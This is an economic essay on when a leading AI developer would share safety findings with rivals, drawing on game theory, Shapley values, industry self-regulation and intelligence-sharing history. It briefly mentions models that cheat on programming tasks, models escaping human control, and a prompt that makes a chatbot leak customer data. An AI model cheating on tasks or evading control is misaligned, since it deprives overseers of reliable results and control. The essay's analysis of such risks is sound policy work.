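A large data holder may have little reason to cooperate even if it has no rivals. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) considered organisations, such as hospitals, that combine models trained on their own records. Combining models reduces random error but adds error because the organisations' patients differ. In one of their examples, two small holders have 5 records each and an expected error of 2, while a large one has 25 records and an expected error of 0.40. If all three combine their models, each small holder's error falls to 1.55. The large holder's random error falls to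 0.29, but the differences between holders add 0.12, so its total error rises to 0.41. The only stable outcome is for the large holder to stay alone and the small ones to work together, which reduces their error to 1.5.

The large holder does better if each participant can choose how much weight to give every other participant's model. In an example with three holders of 30 records and one of 300, this arrangement is best for everyone, but it cuts the small holders' error by 19 per cent and the large holder's by only 2 per cent. Even a small competitive loss or preparation cost could outweigh the large holder's gain.

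Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, added rivalry. They give the example of taxi companies that use data on trips to schedule their drivers. A company with n data points has a cost per unit of service of

a + b / n^β

where a is the cost with a perfect model and b determines how much a better model can save. The exponent β is higher for easier tasks, in which extra data soon make little difference. Another number, γ, measures how similar the companies' products are, and approaches 1 when customers see them as almost identical. The model assumes that all the data are of the same kind and that training costs are negligible.

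In the simplest version, two companies choose how much service to offer, and they either share all their data or none. Company A, with n_A data points, gains from sharing with company B only if

(2 − γ) × (1/n_A^β − 1/(n_A + n_B)^β) > γ × (1/n_B^β − 1/n_A^β)

The left side reflects the fall in A's costs, and the right side reflects the cost advantage A gives up. If A has 80 data points and B has 15, with γ at 0.8 and β at 0.9 (the defaults in Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations), the left side is about 0.003 and the right side about 0.054, so A refuses.

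With these values, A would share only with a partner that held at least 38 per cent of their combined data, or about 50 data points to A's 80. It would accept B, which has 15, only if γ were below about 0.08, so that the two companies hardly competed. A company demands more data from its partner when their products are more similar, when the task is easier, and when companies compete on price, which tends to be a harsher form of competition. In simulations with three or four companies, the groups that shared data were also smaller when products were more alike or tasks were easier.

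### Joining but giving almost nothing

If the companies can bargain over how much each shares, A no longer has to refuse. Tsoy and Konstantinov assumed that the companies choose the bargain that maximises the product of their gains, a standard solution in bargaining theory. The smaller company then shares all its data, while the larger one shares very little if it has far more data and almost everything if the two are close to equal. With 80 and 15 data points and the same values as before, their formula implies that A shares about 1 per cent of its data, less than one data point, and receives all 15 of B's.

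B accepts this lopsided deal because it has so little data that even one more point lowers its costs more than B's 15 points lower A's costs. Safety findings may be different from trip records, which are much alike. However many findings A already has, the next one it receives could reveal its most dangerous failure. The 1 per cent therefore shows that a leader can belong to a club and still withhold nearly everything, but it is not a forecast for AI developers.

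A more recent model, in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026), seems more favourable to sharing. It assumes that firms compete on the quality of their predictions, as hotel booking sites do when they recommend hotels. Better predictions make customers more likely to visit a firm and more likely to buy once they are there. The researchers proved that some form of partial sharing always leaves every firm better off than no sharing, and proposed a contract that improves every firm's predictions by the same proportion, so no firm loses customers to another. Under this contract, the firm with the most data receives everything the others have, and the others receive just enough to improve by the same proportion.

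To see how this would work for unequal firms, suppose A, B and C have 80, 15 and 5 data points, and a firm with n data points makes a suitable recommendation with probability n / (n + 100). Customers choose among the three firms in proportion to these probabilities. The table gives each firm's sales per 10,000 customers.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 3,173 | 273 | 36 |
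| Equal-gain contract | 3,570 | 307 | 41 |
| B and C share everything, A stays out | 2,540 | 357 | 357 |
| All three share everything | 1,667 | 1,667 | 1,667 |

The equal-gain contract raises everyone's sales by 12.5 per cent. A receives 20 data points, B about two and C less than one. B and C could get their data points from each other, so A might not have to share any of its own.

But B and C would both sell more if they shared with each other and left A out. A would then lose a fifth of its sales, so a leader cannot assume that its position is safe outside the club. A would still rather stay out, because it would lose almost half of its sales in a club where everyone shared everything. Full sharing would nevertheless produce the most sales in total.

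Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested their contract on records from the travel website Expedia. Firms' profits rose by between 8 and 68 per cent. The gain was smallest for two unequal firms with an easy prediction task. Those firms held 12,500 and 7,500 records, so they were much closer to equal than A and B, and the researchers acknowledged that the gains might not persist in more unequal markets. But their contract gives members little reason to hide data. In the test, a single firm could raise its profit by at most 0.04 per cent by reporting less than it had.

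Other proposals try to protect members from one another. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a scheme that prevents any member's market share from falling by more than an agreed amount. It objects that such work typically assumes firms will take part without compensation for what they contribute. But *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) found that when many identical firms pool information, the fear of losing access to the pool can outweigh the advantage of withholding information. Exclusion is less of a threat to a leader, because most of the information in the pool is its own.

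### Which safety findings would help a rival

Some safety findings probably have little competitive value, such as a warning about criminals who are targeting every developer, a flaw in software that all of them use, or a harmful prompt that each of them can block within days. Other findings would help a rival compete. A repair for data leaks can win over customers, and an explanation of why a model cheats on programming tasks may help a rival train a more reliable one. A new testing method may be worth more than a report of any single failure, because a rival can keep using it to find others. A finding can also reveal what its owner's unreleased model can do, as Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 did. The leader may therefore be willing to share some kinds of findings and not others. Suppose A has 80 findings and loses 0.05 per rival for each one it shares from one half and 0.55 for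 each from the other half, so that the average loss is still 0.3. If the club required A to share only the less damaging half, and B and C still shared everything, A would learn 20 findings and lose 4.

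## The view that the leader gains enough to share without payment

When A holds 80 of 100 findings, B 15 and C 5, A loses 28 by joining a club that would leave the three developers 140 better off in total. The estimate of A's loss leaves out three reasons A might join without payment: an accident at B or C could hurt A as well, A may no longer be ahead next year, and A may get more use out of a finding than its rivals do.

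### Accidents that harm a whole industry

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One company operated the plant, but shares in American electricity companies generally fell. Nearly thirty years later, Barnett and King (2008) wrote in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that regulators had approved no new nuclear plant in the United States since the accident.

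Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry. Its first chairman explained why: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and dramatic improvement after it. He credited INPO with much of that improvement.

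A well-run operator needed the worst-run plants to improve, because running its own plants even better could not protect it from the next accident. It therefore had a reason to help them without payment. It also lost little by helping, since most American electricity companies then served separate regions and did not compete for customers. For the leader, S was therefore large and D was close to zero.

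Chemical companies do compete, and they too have suffered for one another's accidents. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers then became wary of chemical operations in general, including harmless ones. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme. Its members hoped to improve the industry's reputation, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

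In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described the reputation that firms in an industry share as a *reputation commons*. Outsiders who cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one judge the whole industry by its accidents, so any firm can damage the reputation that all of them depend on.

Barnett and King studied 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, roughly what the firms at fault lost on average over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. Other firms also lost less when the firm at fault was large, so a leader may have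 particular reason to worry about accidents at small followers.

Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' common reputation without making them much safer. Earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggested that the programme worked through openness, since companies gave tours of their plants and coordinated their response when something went wrong. AI developers might likewise protect their common reputation by reassuring the public, without telling one another anything useful.

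Firms outside the programme benefited from the calmer public as much as its members did, so an ordinary firm could have had the same benefit without joining. A leader has less opportunity to do this. B still receives A's 80 findings and becomes safer if C stays out of the club, but nobody else can supply those findings if A stays out.

How large would the gain from safer rivals have to be? In the example, A learns 20 findings and loses 48 by passing on 160. If each finding passed on saves A an amount s by making a rival's accident less likely, A joins when

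20 + 160s > 48

or when s is above the break-even value of 0.175. If the club let A listen without sharing, s would have to exceed 0.3.

Suppose a finding is worth $100,000 to whoever learns it. The findings A shares must then save it $2.8 million in total. If A is worth $100 billion and an accident at a rival would cut that by 1.1 per cent, as after Bhopal, A would lose $1.1 billion, so its findings would need to reduce the chance of such an accident by only a quarter of a percentage point. But a company of that size might value a finding at $10 million, and the findings would then have to reduce the chance by 25 percentage points. If the accident could destroy half of A's value, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points would be enough, and sharing looks worthwhile again.

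The reputation commons disappears if outsiders can tell the firms apart. If hospitals and banks can see that A's models are safer, an accident at B may send B's customers to A, which would make S negative. If A expects this, it will spend its money on proving it is different, perhaps through outside audits, rather than on helping B.

The leader's gain from sharing also depends on which developer is likely to cause the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm has run ahead of safety research, so the follower adds no danger and the leader would gain nothing by making it more careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumed instead that a catastrophe can begin at any laboratory and ruin the rest,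 which gives a leader a stake in every rival's safety.

The two assumptions suit different dangers. Perhaps only the most capable models could escape human control. But a criminal who wants help with a weapon can use any model that is capable enough and poorly protected. A therefore has more reason to share a way of blocking requests for help with weapons than a way of controlling models that B cannot yet build. Even in Gan's model, A considers only its own losses, as Olson's large member considers only its own share of the benefit.

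### A lead that may not last

A developer that leads today may be glad of the club tomorrow. Suppose the club meets every quarter, and the three developers make 100 new findings between meetings. Chance decides each time which of them makes 80, which makes 15 and which makes 5. A developer that cannot predict its position expects the average of the three net gains in the original example:

(−28 + 76 + 92) / 3 = 46.7

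Suppose also that the club permanently expels any developer that stays away once. The current leader then weighs a loss of 28 now against an average gain of 46.7 in every later round. How much those rounds count depends on its *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. A gain two rounds away is worth δ², and so on, so all the later rounds together are worth

46.7 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 46.7 × δ / (1 − δ)

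The leader joins if this is more than 28, which requires δ to be above 28 / (28 + 46.7), or 0.375. Most companies' δ would be well above that. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the quarterly δ is about 0.976.

But a developer with the best testing team this quarter will probably still have it in the next. Suppose chance reshuffles the positions only once every m rounds on average, with a probability of 1/m in each round. If V is the value to the leader of staying in the club, then

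V = −28 + δ × [(1 − 1/m) × V + (1/m) × 46.7 / (1 − δ)]

The first term in the square brackets covers the case in which the leader keeps its position. The second covers a reshuffle, after which each round is worth 46.7 on average. The leader is indifferent when V is zero, and solving for δ shows that it joins if

δ > 0.6m / (1 + 0.6m)

where 0.6 is the ratio of 28 to 46.7.

| Average number of rounds between reshuffles (m) | Discount factor above which the leader joins |
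|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| No reshuffles | The leader never joins |

Interest rates alone would rarely keep the leader out. With δ at 0.976, it would join even if reshuffles came only every 17 years. But δ also depends on the chance that there will be no next round. If the club has a one-in-five chance of collapsing each quarter, δ falls to about 0.78, and the leader joins only if reshuffles come at least once every six quarters or so.

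A company that expects to stay ahead permanently does not have this reason to share. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cited research suggesting that open-ended technology races tend to end with one entrenched leader. How often the lead has changed hands among AI developers is an empirical question.

The calculation also relies heavily on the threat of expulsion, which B and C may be unwilling to carry out. Together they gain 168 in a round when A is in the club and leading, but only 14 without A, so they would be tempted to let A back in. If developers could stay away while ahead and return when behind, they all would. The club would then never contain the quarter's leader, and the average gain would fall from 46.7 a round to 4.7.

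### What the leader can do with other developers' findings

The example values every finding at 1, whoever learns it. In practice, a developer with an excellent research team might recognise a rival's odd bug report as a clue to a serious fault in its own model. For the findings alone to make joining worthwhile, A would have to get more than 2.4 times the assumed value from each one, because 20 × 2.4 = 48.

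Sinha and Cusumano (1991), in *Complementary Resources and Cooperative Research*, made a related argument about joint research between competitors. In their model, firms with very different skills prefer to cooperate on applied research, where they can keep more of the benefit for themselves. Large firms have more incentive to cooperate because they are better able to profit from the results. This seemed to explain why rival companies in Japan, often large ones, cooperated on applied rather than basic research.

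A can compare each new finding with its 80 old ones, but B and C receive A's stock and can make the same comparisons, so a large stock of findings is not an advantage of the same kind. Joining gives A 1,790 new pairs of findings to compare, while B gains 4,845 and C gains 4,940. Complementary knowledge helps A only if A has something that it does not hand over with its findings, such as skilled researchers or computing power.

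Sinha and Cusumano also found that firms prefer the smallest possible partner, to limit how widely they share the results. In the example, A would lose 9 by pairing with B alone and 19 by pairing with C alone, if both compete with it equally hard. But if C were such a minor competitor that A lost only 0.05 per finding, A would gain 1 from the exchange with C. The least risky partner may be one that doesn't compete with A, and Sinha and Cusumano suggested universities and nonprofit institutions. A could get complementary skills from a university with little harm to its competitive position, though B and C would remain as unsafe as before unless the university passed on what it learned.

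A leader has a stronger reason to share when each finding leads to the next. Suppose the leader, A, explains a fault to B, B uses the explanation to discover a deeper fault and tells A about it, and they continue until one of them gets stuck. If B cannot make its next discovery until A shares its own, A ends the exchange by staying silent and may learn less as a result.

Economists have worked out when such a conversation between competitors can continue. Let θ be the fraction of A's customers for whom B also competes, p the chance that the listener comes up with the next idea, and b the value of each idea relative to the one before. Set the value of A's latest idea at 1. If A keeps it, A profits from it on all its customers and earns 1. If A shares it, competition removes the profit on the customers they both want, but A can expect further ideas worth pb + (pb)² + (pb)³ and so on. Its expected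 profit is then

(1 − θ) / (1 − pb)

which is at least 1 if pb ≥ θ. If the listener succeeds half the time and each idea is worth nine-tenths of the last, pb is 0.45. A therefore keeps talking to a rival that competes for up to 45 per cent of its customers.

A firm with a large stock of ideas has less reason to start such a conversation. B may have to understand everything A has discovered before it can add anything, so A gives away many ideas in the hope of receiving one. In the table, the first idea is worth 10, p and b are as before, and the two firms compete for 20 per cent of A's customers.

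| Ideas A must explain first | A's profit if it keeps them | A's expected profit if it explains them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 21.1 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 54.6 |

A starts the conversation if it has one or two ideas but not if it has three or more. Two developers that have exchanged findings from the beginning may keep doing so, while one that has worked alone for years does not share what it knows.

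### When safer rivals take more risk

The main objection to the shared-risk argument is that B may use A's findings to take bigger chances, as a driver may go faster after fitting better brakes. Researchers call this *risk compensation*.

Suppose B can release a new model early or wait until it has done more testing. An accident would cost B $50 million and would cost A $40 million. The chance of an accident is 25 per cent if B releases early and 5 per cent if it waits. Releasing early would bring B an extra $8 million in sales but $12.5 million in expected accident costs, an expected net loss of $4.5 million. Waiting has an expected loss of $2.5 million, so B waits.

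A then shares findings that reduce the two probabilities to 12 and 2 per cent. Releasing early would now bring B a net gain of $2 million, while waiting would cost it $1 million, so B releases early. Sharing has therefore raised the chance of an accident from 5 to 12 per cent and A's expected loss from $2 million to $4.8 million, even before counting any competitive loss.

The result depends on how much B gains from speed and how thoroughly A's findings solve the problem. The table shows the chance of an accident after B has chosen. "Thorough" findings reduce the two probabilities to 4 and 1 per cent.

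| B's extra sales from an early release | No findings shared | Partial findings | Thorough findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 5% (waits) | 2% (waits) | 4% (releases early) |
| $8 million | 5% (waits) | 12% (releases early) | 4% (releases early) |
| $12 million | 25% (releases early) | 12% (releases early) | 4% (releases early) |

A gains most by sharing with a rival that is already taking the larger risk, because that rival has no riskier option. If the rival is being cautious, A might do better to wait until it has a thorough solution.

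In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that race to deploy a dangerous technology. They find that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. If the rivals are highly hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower cuts corners while it is behind, so the danger falls once it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, it holds back until it has caught up.

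A desperate rival may therefore become more careful if A's findings help it close the gap, though A would then lose its lead. Some experimental evidence suggests that position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their place in the race and on how others had played. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, a participant's measured willingness to take risks did not significantly predict unsafe choices.

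The early work on cooperation between AI companies did not use formal models. Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make it easier:

- the companies trust one another
- they gain a lot if all of them cooperate
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not
- a company gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation
- all of them lose a lot if none cooperates

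The last condition resembles the shared risk that united the nuclear operators. But Askell and colleagues wrote about how carefully companies develop AI, and a company can be careful without telling its rivals anything.

In later models, rivals respond to the information they receive. A shared finding may reveal how capable A is, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled how such knowledge affects states racing for a military technology. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back drastically on safety to win. Overall, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead makes victory very likely.

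The model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests that different kinds of safety knowledge can have opposite effects. Their two firms can race at full speed, which is 1, or stay level with safety research, which advances at a lower speed, g. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, where α is the effect of a firm's own progress and β the harm from its rival's. If both stay level with safety research, profits grow at only g times that rate, but there is no risk of disaster. In the simplest version, running ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster, λ. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety research then do better by holding back than by racing forever if

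λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Suppose α − β is 20 per cent a year and g is 0.5, so the right side is 10 per cent. If λ is 12 per cent a year, both firms do better by holding back, and they face no risk. If A shares a repair that makes reckless development less dangerous, reducing λ to 8 per cent, racing becomes more profitable, and both firms may end up facing that 8 per cent risk. But if A shares a method that speeds up safety research, raising g to 0.7, the right side falls to 6 per cent, and holding back remains better even with λ at 8 per cent. Sharing can therefore encourage or discourage a race, depending on what A shares. Either firm may still be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide its progress for a time.

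Gan's calculations suggest that shared safety work might achieve little if laboratories keep racing. In an illustrative scenario, three laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall to 54 per cent. If they all followed a rule that limited research to the pace best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would be 4 per cent.

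Gan found that the laboratories would also slow to that pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. But the leader would have to publish the research that keeps it ahead, as well as what it knows about failures, and would give up its lead entirely.

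## The view that the leader must be paid in money, access or control

In the example of three developers with 80, 15 and 5 findings, A loses 28 by joining the club without being paid, while B gains 76 and C gains 92. B and C could therefore pay A to join and still be much better off. If a leader stays out of a club like this one, the members have failed to arrange a payment that would have been worth making.

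### How much the followers could pay

B and C together gain 168 if A joins and 14 if they share only with each other, so A's presence is worth 154 to them. Any payment to A between 28 and 154 leaves all three developers better off than if A stayed out, as long as B pays at most 75.5 and C at most 78.5. Those limits allow for the 0.5 that B would gain from a club with C alone, and the 13.5 that C would gain from it.

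The range is so wide that they may disagree about the price. A could ask for 150 while B and C offer 30, and everyone would gain at either price. B and C may also disagree about who pays. C could pay the minimum of 28 by itself and still be 50.5 better off than without A, so B may wait for C to pay. A can prevent this by refusing to share with a developer that does not pay.

### Dividing the gain by contribution

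The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group gains by cooperating. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the group's total when it joins. A member's *Shapley value*, its share under the rule, is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

To calculate it, we need the value each possible club would create. When a developer passes a finding to a rival, the rival gains 1 and the owner loses 0.3, so the two together gain 0.7. A and B hold 95 findings between them, so a club of the two would create 66.5. A and C would create 59.5, and B and C would create 14. If all three join, each of the 100 findings goes to two rivals, which creates 140. A developer on its own creates nothing.

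| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| B, A, C | 66.5 | 0 | 73.5 |
| B, C, A | 126 | 0 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 59.5 | 80.5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 126 | 14 | 0 |
| Average | 63 | 40.25 | 36.75 |

In the top row, A arrives first and adds nothing. B's arrival raises the total from 0 to 66.5, and C's arrival raises it to 140, so C adds 73.5.

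Without payment, A would lose 28, so it must receive 91 to end up with 63. B pays 35.75, which reduces its gain from 76 to 40.25, and C pays 55.25, which reduces its gain from 92 to 36.75. C has the fewest findings and pays the most, because it learns the most. No two developers could do better by leaving the third out. A and B, for example, have 103.25 between them under this division but would have only 66.5 without C.

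The same payments result if the developers charge one another 0.65 per finding, which is halfway between the owner's loss of 0.3 and the recipient's gain of 1. B takes 80 findings from A and gives 15 back, so it owes A 42.25 for the other 65. C owes A 48.75 for a net 75 findings, which brings A's income to 91. C also owes B 6.5 because it takes ten more findings from B than it gives back.

A price per finding works better than a lump sum. If A had received its lump sum of 91, it would save 0.3 each time it quietly kept a finding from a rival, but if it were paid 0.65 per finding, it would lose 0.35 by doing so. The price also rewards A for what it discovers next year. But A could earn more by reporting one failure as three, so the club needs somebody to decide what counts as a finding.

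These figures assume that sharing does not affect a developer outside the club. In a competitive market it probably would. If A and B shared with each other and left C out, C might lose customers to both and would then pay more than 55.25 to get in. A might accept less than 91 if it feared that B and C would catch up by working together.

### Balancing payments between rivals

Companies that share technology have used a similar method. In *Horizontal Collusion and Innovation*, Baumol (1992) examined technology-sharing agreements between competitors, in which a firm that contributes less can make a balancing payment to one that contributes more. The firms can estimate what each will contribute over the life of the agreement and settle the difference, without pricing every item.

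Eaton and Eswaran (1997), in *Technology-Trading Coalitions in Supergames*, showed that rivals can keep trading technical information over the long run if they eject any firm that cheats. This threat would not deter an unpaid leader, because A would be 28 a round better off if ejected. If A were paid 91 a round, it would lose 63 a round by being ejected. Payment therefore gives the club a way to punish its leader for cheating.

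To set a balancing payment, the firms must agree on what each contribution is worth. They may be able to do this for a manufacturing process, because an engineer can estimate its savings. It is harder for a safety finding, because its main benefit may be preventing an accident.

### Pricing a finding before anyone has read it

Suppose A tells B that it has found a prompt that makes B's chatbot disclose customers' data, and asks $500,000 for it. B cannot judge whether the problem is serious without seeing the prompt, but once B has seen it, B can fix the problem without paying.

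Arrow (1962) wrote in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that selling information poses a basic problem, because "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". He noted that a buyer might instead rely on the average value of similar information in the past. A club does much the same when it sets a flat price per finding or an annual subscription.

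Average prices work badly for unusual findings. Suppose one of A's findings is worth 6 to each rival but costs A 2 for each rival that learns it. At the average price of 0.65, A keeps it to itself, although B and C would each have paid 4. The club then receives A's ordinary findings but not the one its members most need. Arrow expected buyers who rely on averages to buy the wrong amount of information.

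The members could pay into a fund in advance and divide it a year later, according to how useful each finding turned out to be. B would then have paid before reading a finding, so it could not refuse to pay afterwards. But B might still understate how much A's findings had helped, since only B knows what it repaired.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious answer. The buyer and seller each send an AI agent into a *trusted execution environment*, computer hardware designed to hide the data it is processing from anyone outside. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which evaluates it and makes an offer within a set budget. The system releases the invention and the payment together if both agents accept, and deletes everything if either refuses.

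In their model, a seller that keeps its invention can earn a fraction α of its full value. The two agents split the gain from trade equally, so the buyer pays

(1 + α) / 2

of the value. If α is 0.3, the price is 0.65, the same as the price that the Shapley value implies for A's findings.

Such hardware is not perfectly secure, so the seller can divide a secret among machines from several providers, in such a way that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose a theft has a probability p of being noticed at each provider, and every colluder pays a penalty C if anyone notices. The colluders would share the value of the secret equally. They have no reason to steal it if it is worth no more than

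k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With p at 50 per cent and C at $10 million, a single provider can protect a secret worth up to $10 million. If three providers have to collude, the limit rises to $210 million. Stephenson and colleagues found that sellers whose secrets are worth more than the limit would still do better to disclose part of them than nothing. They also found that a cap on the buyer's budget and a minimum price for the seller would contain most of the damage from the agents' mistakes.

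This would suit some safety findings better than others. An agent could test a harmful prompt on a copy of B's model inside the sealed environment, but it would have more trouble judging a theory about why models cheat on programming tasks. The protection also ends once B buys the findings. Arrow pointed out that any one buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly, because information costs little to reproduce. B could sell A's findings to C for less than A charges, so the club would still need a rule against resale and some way to enforce it.

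### Followers that cannot pay

The exchanges through which organisations warn one another of cyberattacks already charge members but do not pay them for what they contribute. Health-ISAC, which serves the health sector, charges from $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue below $100 million to $95,000 for those with $100 billion or more. All members receive the same benefits. The fee scale only loosely resembles Olson's rule that members should share extra costs in proportion to their benefits. An organisation with revenue of $50 million pays about 50 times as large a share of its revenue as one with revenue of $100 billion.

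A leader with large revenue would pay the top fee and also supply most of the information. Waiving the fee would save the leader at most $95,000. If each finding is worth $100,000, A needs $2.8 million to break even.

Higher fees might drive out the members that most need help. For more than 20 years, federal money let American state and local governments join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) for free. The government withdrew its support in 2025, and the centre began to charge. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that eight months after the funding ended, membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618. Some that left could not afford the fee. Others had already set their budgets for the year, and Kentucky decided membership was not worth the money.

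The centre lost a much smaller share of its information than of its members. Its sensors and other sources of data on attacks declined only slightly, and the head of the nonprofit that runs it said its information was as good as before. Most of the members that left had probably been followers with little information to share. A club that charges enough to pay its leader could therefore keep most of its knowledge and still fail to protect the public, if attackers turn to the organisations that have dropped out.

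The usual reply is that somebody else can pay for the poorest members. The nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC gives free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 members in its smallest category. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee (2026), one of the centre's executives, presented its growth past 5,000 paying members as proof of its value. That is little more than a quarter of its former membership, but it shows that thousands of public bodies will pay for such information. The government's withdrawal also shows the danger of relying on an outside sponsor.

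The leading AI developers could afford to pay one another if findings were cheap. C's bill of 55.25 comes to about $5.5 million at $100,000 per finding, but to more than $550 million at $10 million per finding. A small developer might not have that much money, even if the findings were worth the price. C could not easily cover the bill with its own findings either, because it has only five and the bill equals the price of 85 findings at 0.65 each.

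### Paying in access

A club that doesn't use money can reward its leader by giving it more information than the others get. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a scheme for organisations that pool data to train models. It excludes money partly because many participants, such as hospitals, may have valuable data but little funding.

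A trusted central party collects everyone's data, calculates each participant's Shapley value, φ, and trains a separate model for each of them. The value of participant i's model is

(φ_i / φ_max)^ρ × v

where φ_max is the largest Shapley value and v is the value of a model trained on all the data. The participants choose ρ, a number between 0 and 1. The largest contributor receives the best model whatever they choose. The central party gives the others weaker models by adding random noise to the data that they did not supply. At a ρ of 1, the value of each model is proportional to its owner's contribution. At 0, everybody gets the best one.

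Strictly proportional rewards can drive small participants away. In an example from the paper, one participant's data is worth 7 alone, another's is worth 5, and the two together are worth 8. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3. When ρ is 1, the larger participant receives a model worth 8 and the smaller one receives a model worth 4.8, which is worse than the one it could have trained alone. Lowering ρ to 0.5 raises the value of the smaller participant's model to about 6.2.

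A central party could apply the formula to safety findings by passing on only some of them. A, B and C have no findings in common, so their contributions are 80, 15 and 5, and v is 100. The table assumes that B and C receive each other's findings before any of A's. It also includes the loss of 0.3 each time a rival receives a finding, a loss that is not part of the original scheme.

| ρ | Findings B ends up with | Findings C ends up with | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain | Total |
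|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6 | 20 | −1.1 | −1.4 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 25 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 17 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 44 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 72.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | −28 | 76 | 92 | 140 |

At a ρ of 0.5, all three developers do better than they would without A, even though none of them pays another. At 0.3, A only just gains from joining, and if ρ is much lower, A leaves. Without payments, the club can therefore create little more than half of the 140 that it could create with them. It rewards A by withholding findings from B and C, whose customers remain exposed to failures that A already understands.

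A club that used this method would have to measure contributions well. Sim and colleagues pointed out that a participant with little data can deserve a large reward if nobody else has anything like it, while one with a lot may add little if others hold similar data. Their own measure was imperfect, since in tests on diabetes records and house prices, participants' predictions usually improved but got worse about 15 per cent of the time.

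Later work has changed how such schemes value a contribution. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) measures it in relative rather than absolute terms and proves similar guarantees of fairness and stability. In one example from *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), a participant that accepts weaker privacy protection for its data earns a higher Shapley value, while the others' values fall. A club of AI developers might likewise give fuller access to a member that explains its findings in detail than to one that removes most of the useful parts.

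### Paying in control

A leader may want a say over the club's rules more than it wants money or information. In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, Walsh (2007) studied how the United States shared intelligence with West Germany and Britain early in the Cold War. He argued that governments often create a hierarchy when they want one another's secrets but fear betrayal. The dominant partner interprets the agreement, monitors the others and punishes violations. The others accept this in return for intelligence, money or protection.

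In West Germany, the United States worked with a group of former German army intelligence officers under Reinhard Gehlen. American officials valued the group's knowledge of the Soviet military but worried that Soviet agents had infiltrated it and that former Nazis on its staff were open to blackmail. The Americans paid for much of the group's work, placed their own people in its offices, decided what information it should look for, and insisted on knowing who worked there. The arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO.

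The Germans, however, had the knowledge that their partner lacked. They received money for it and gave up control, so the case shows that a rich partner will pay a well-informed one and demand control in return. A, by contrast, would both supply the knowledge and receive control.

The American agreement with Britain is a closer parallel. The United States had much larger intelligence agencies and paid most of the cost of joint technical collection. Walsh judged that Britain gained far more from the expectation that the two would share nearly everything. American staff in Britain and its territories gained direct access to most of the raw signals intelligence collected there. Both countries followed common security procedures, and they are believed to have agreed on how widely each could circulate the other's intelligence within its own government.

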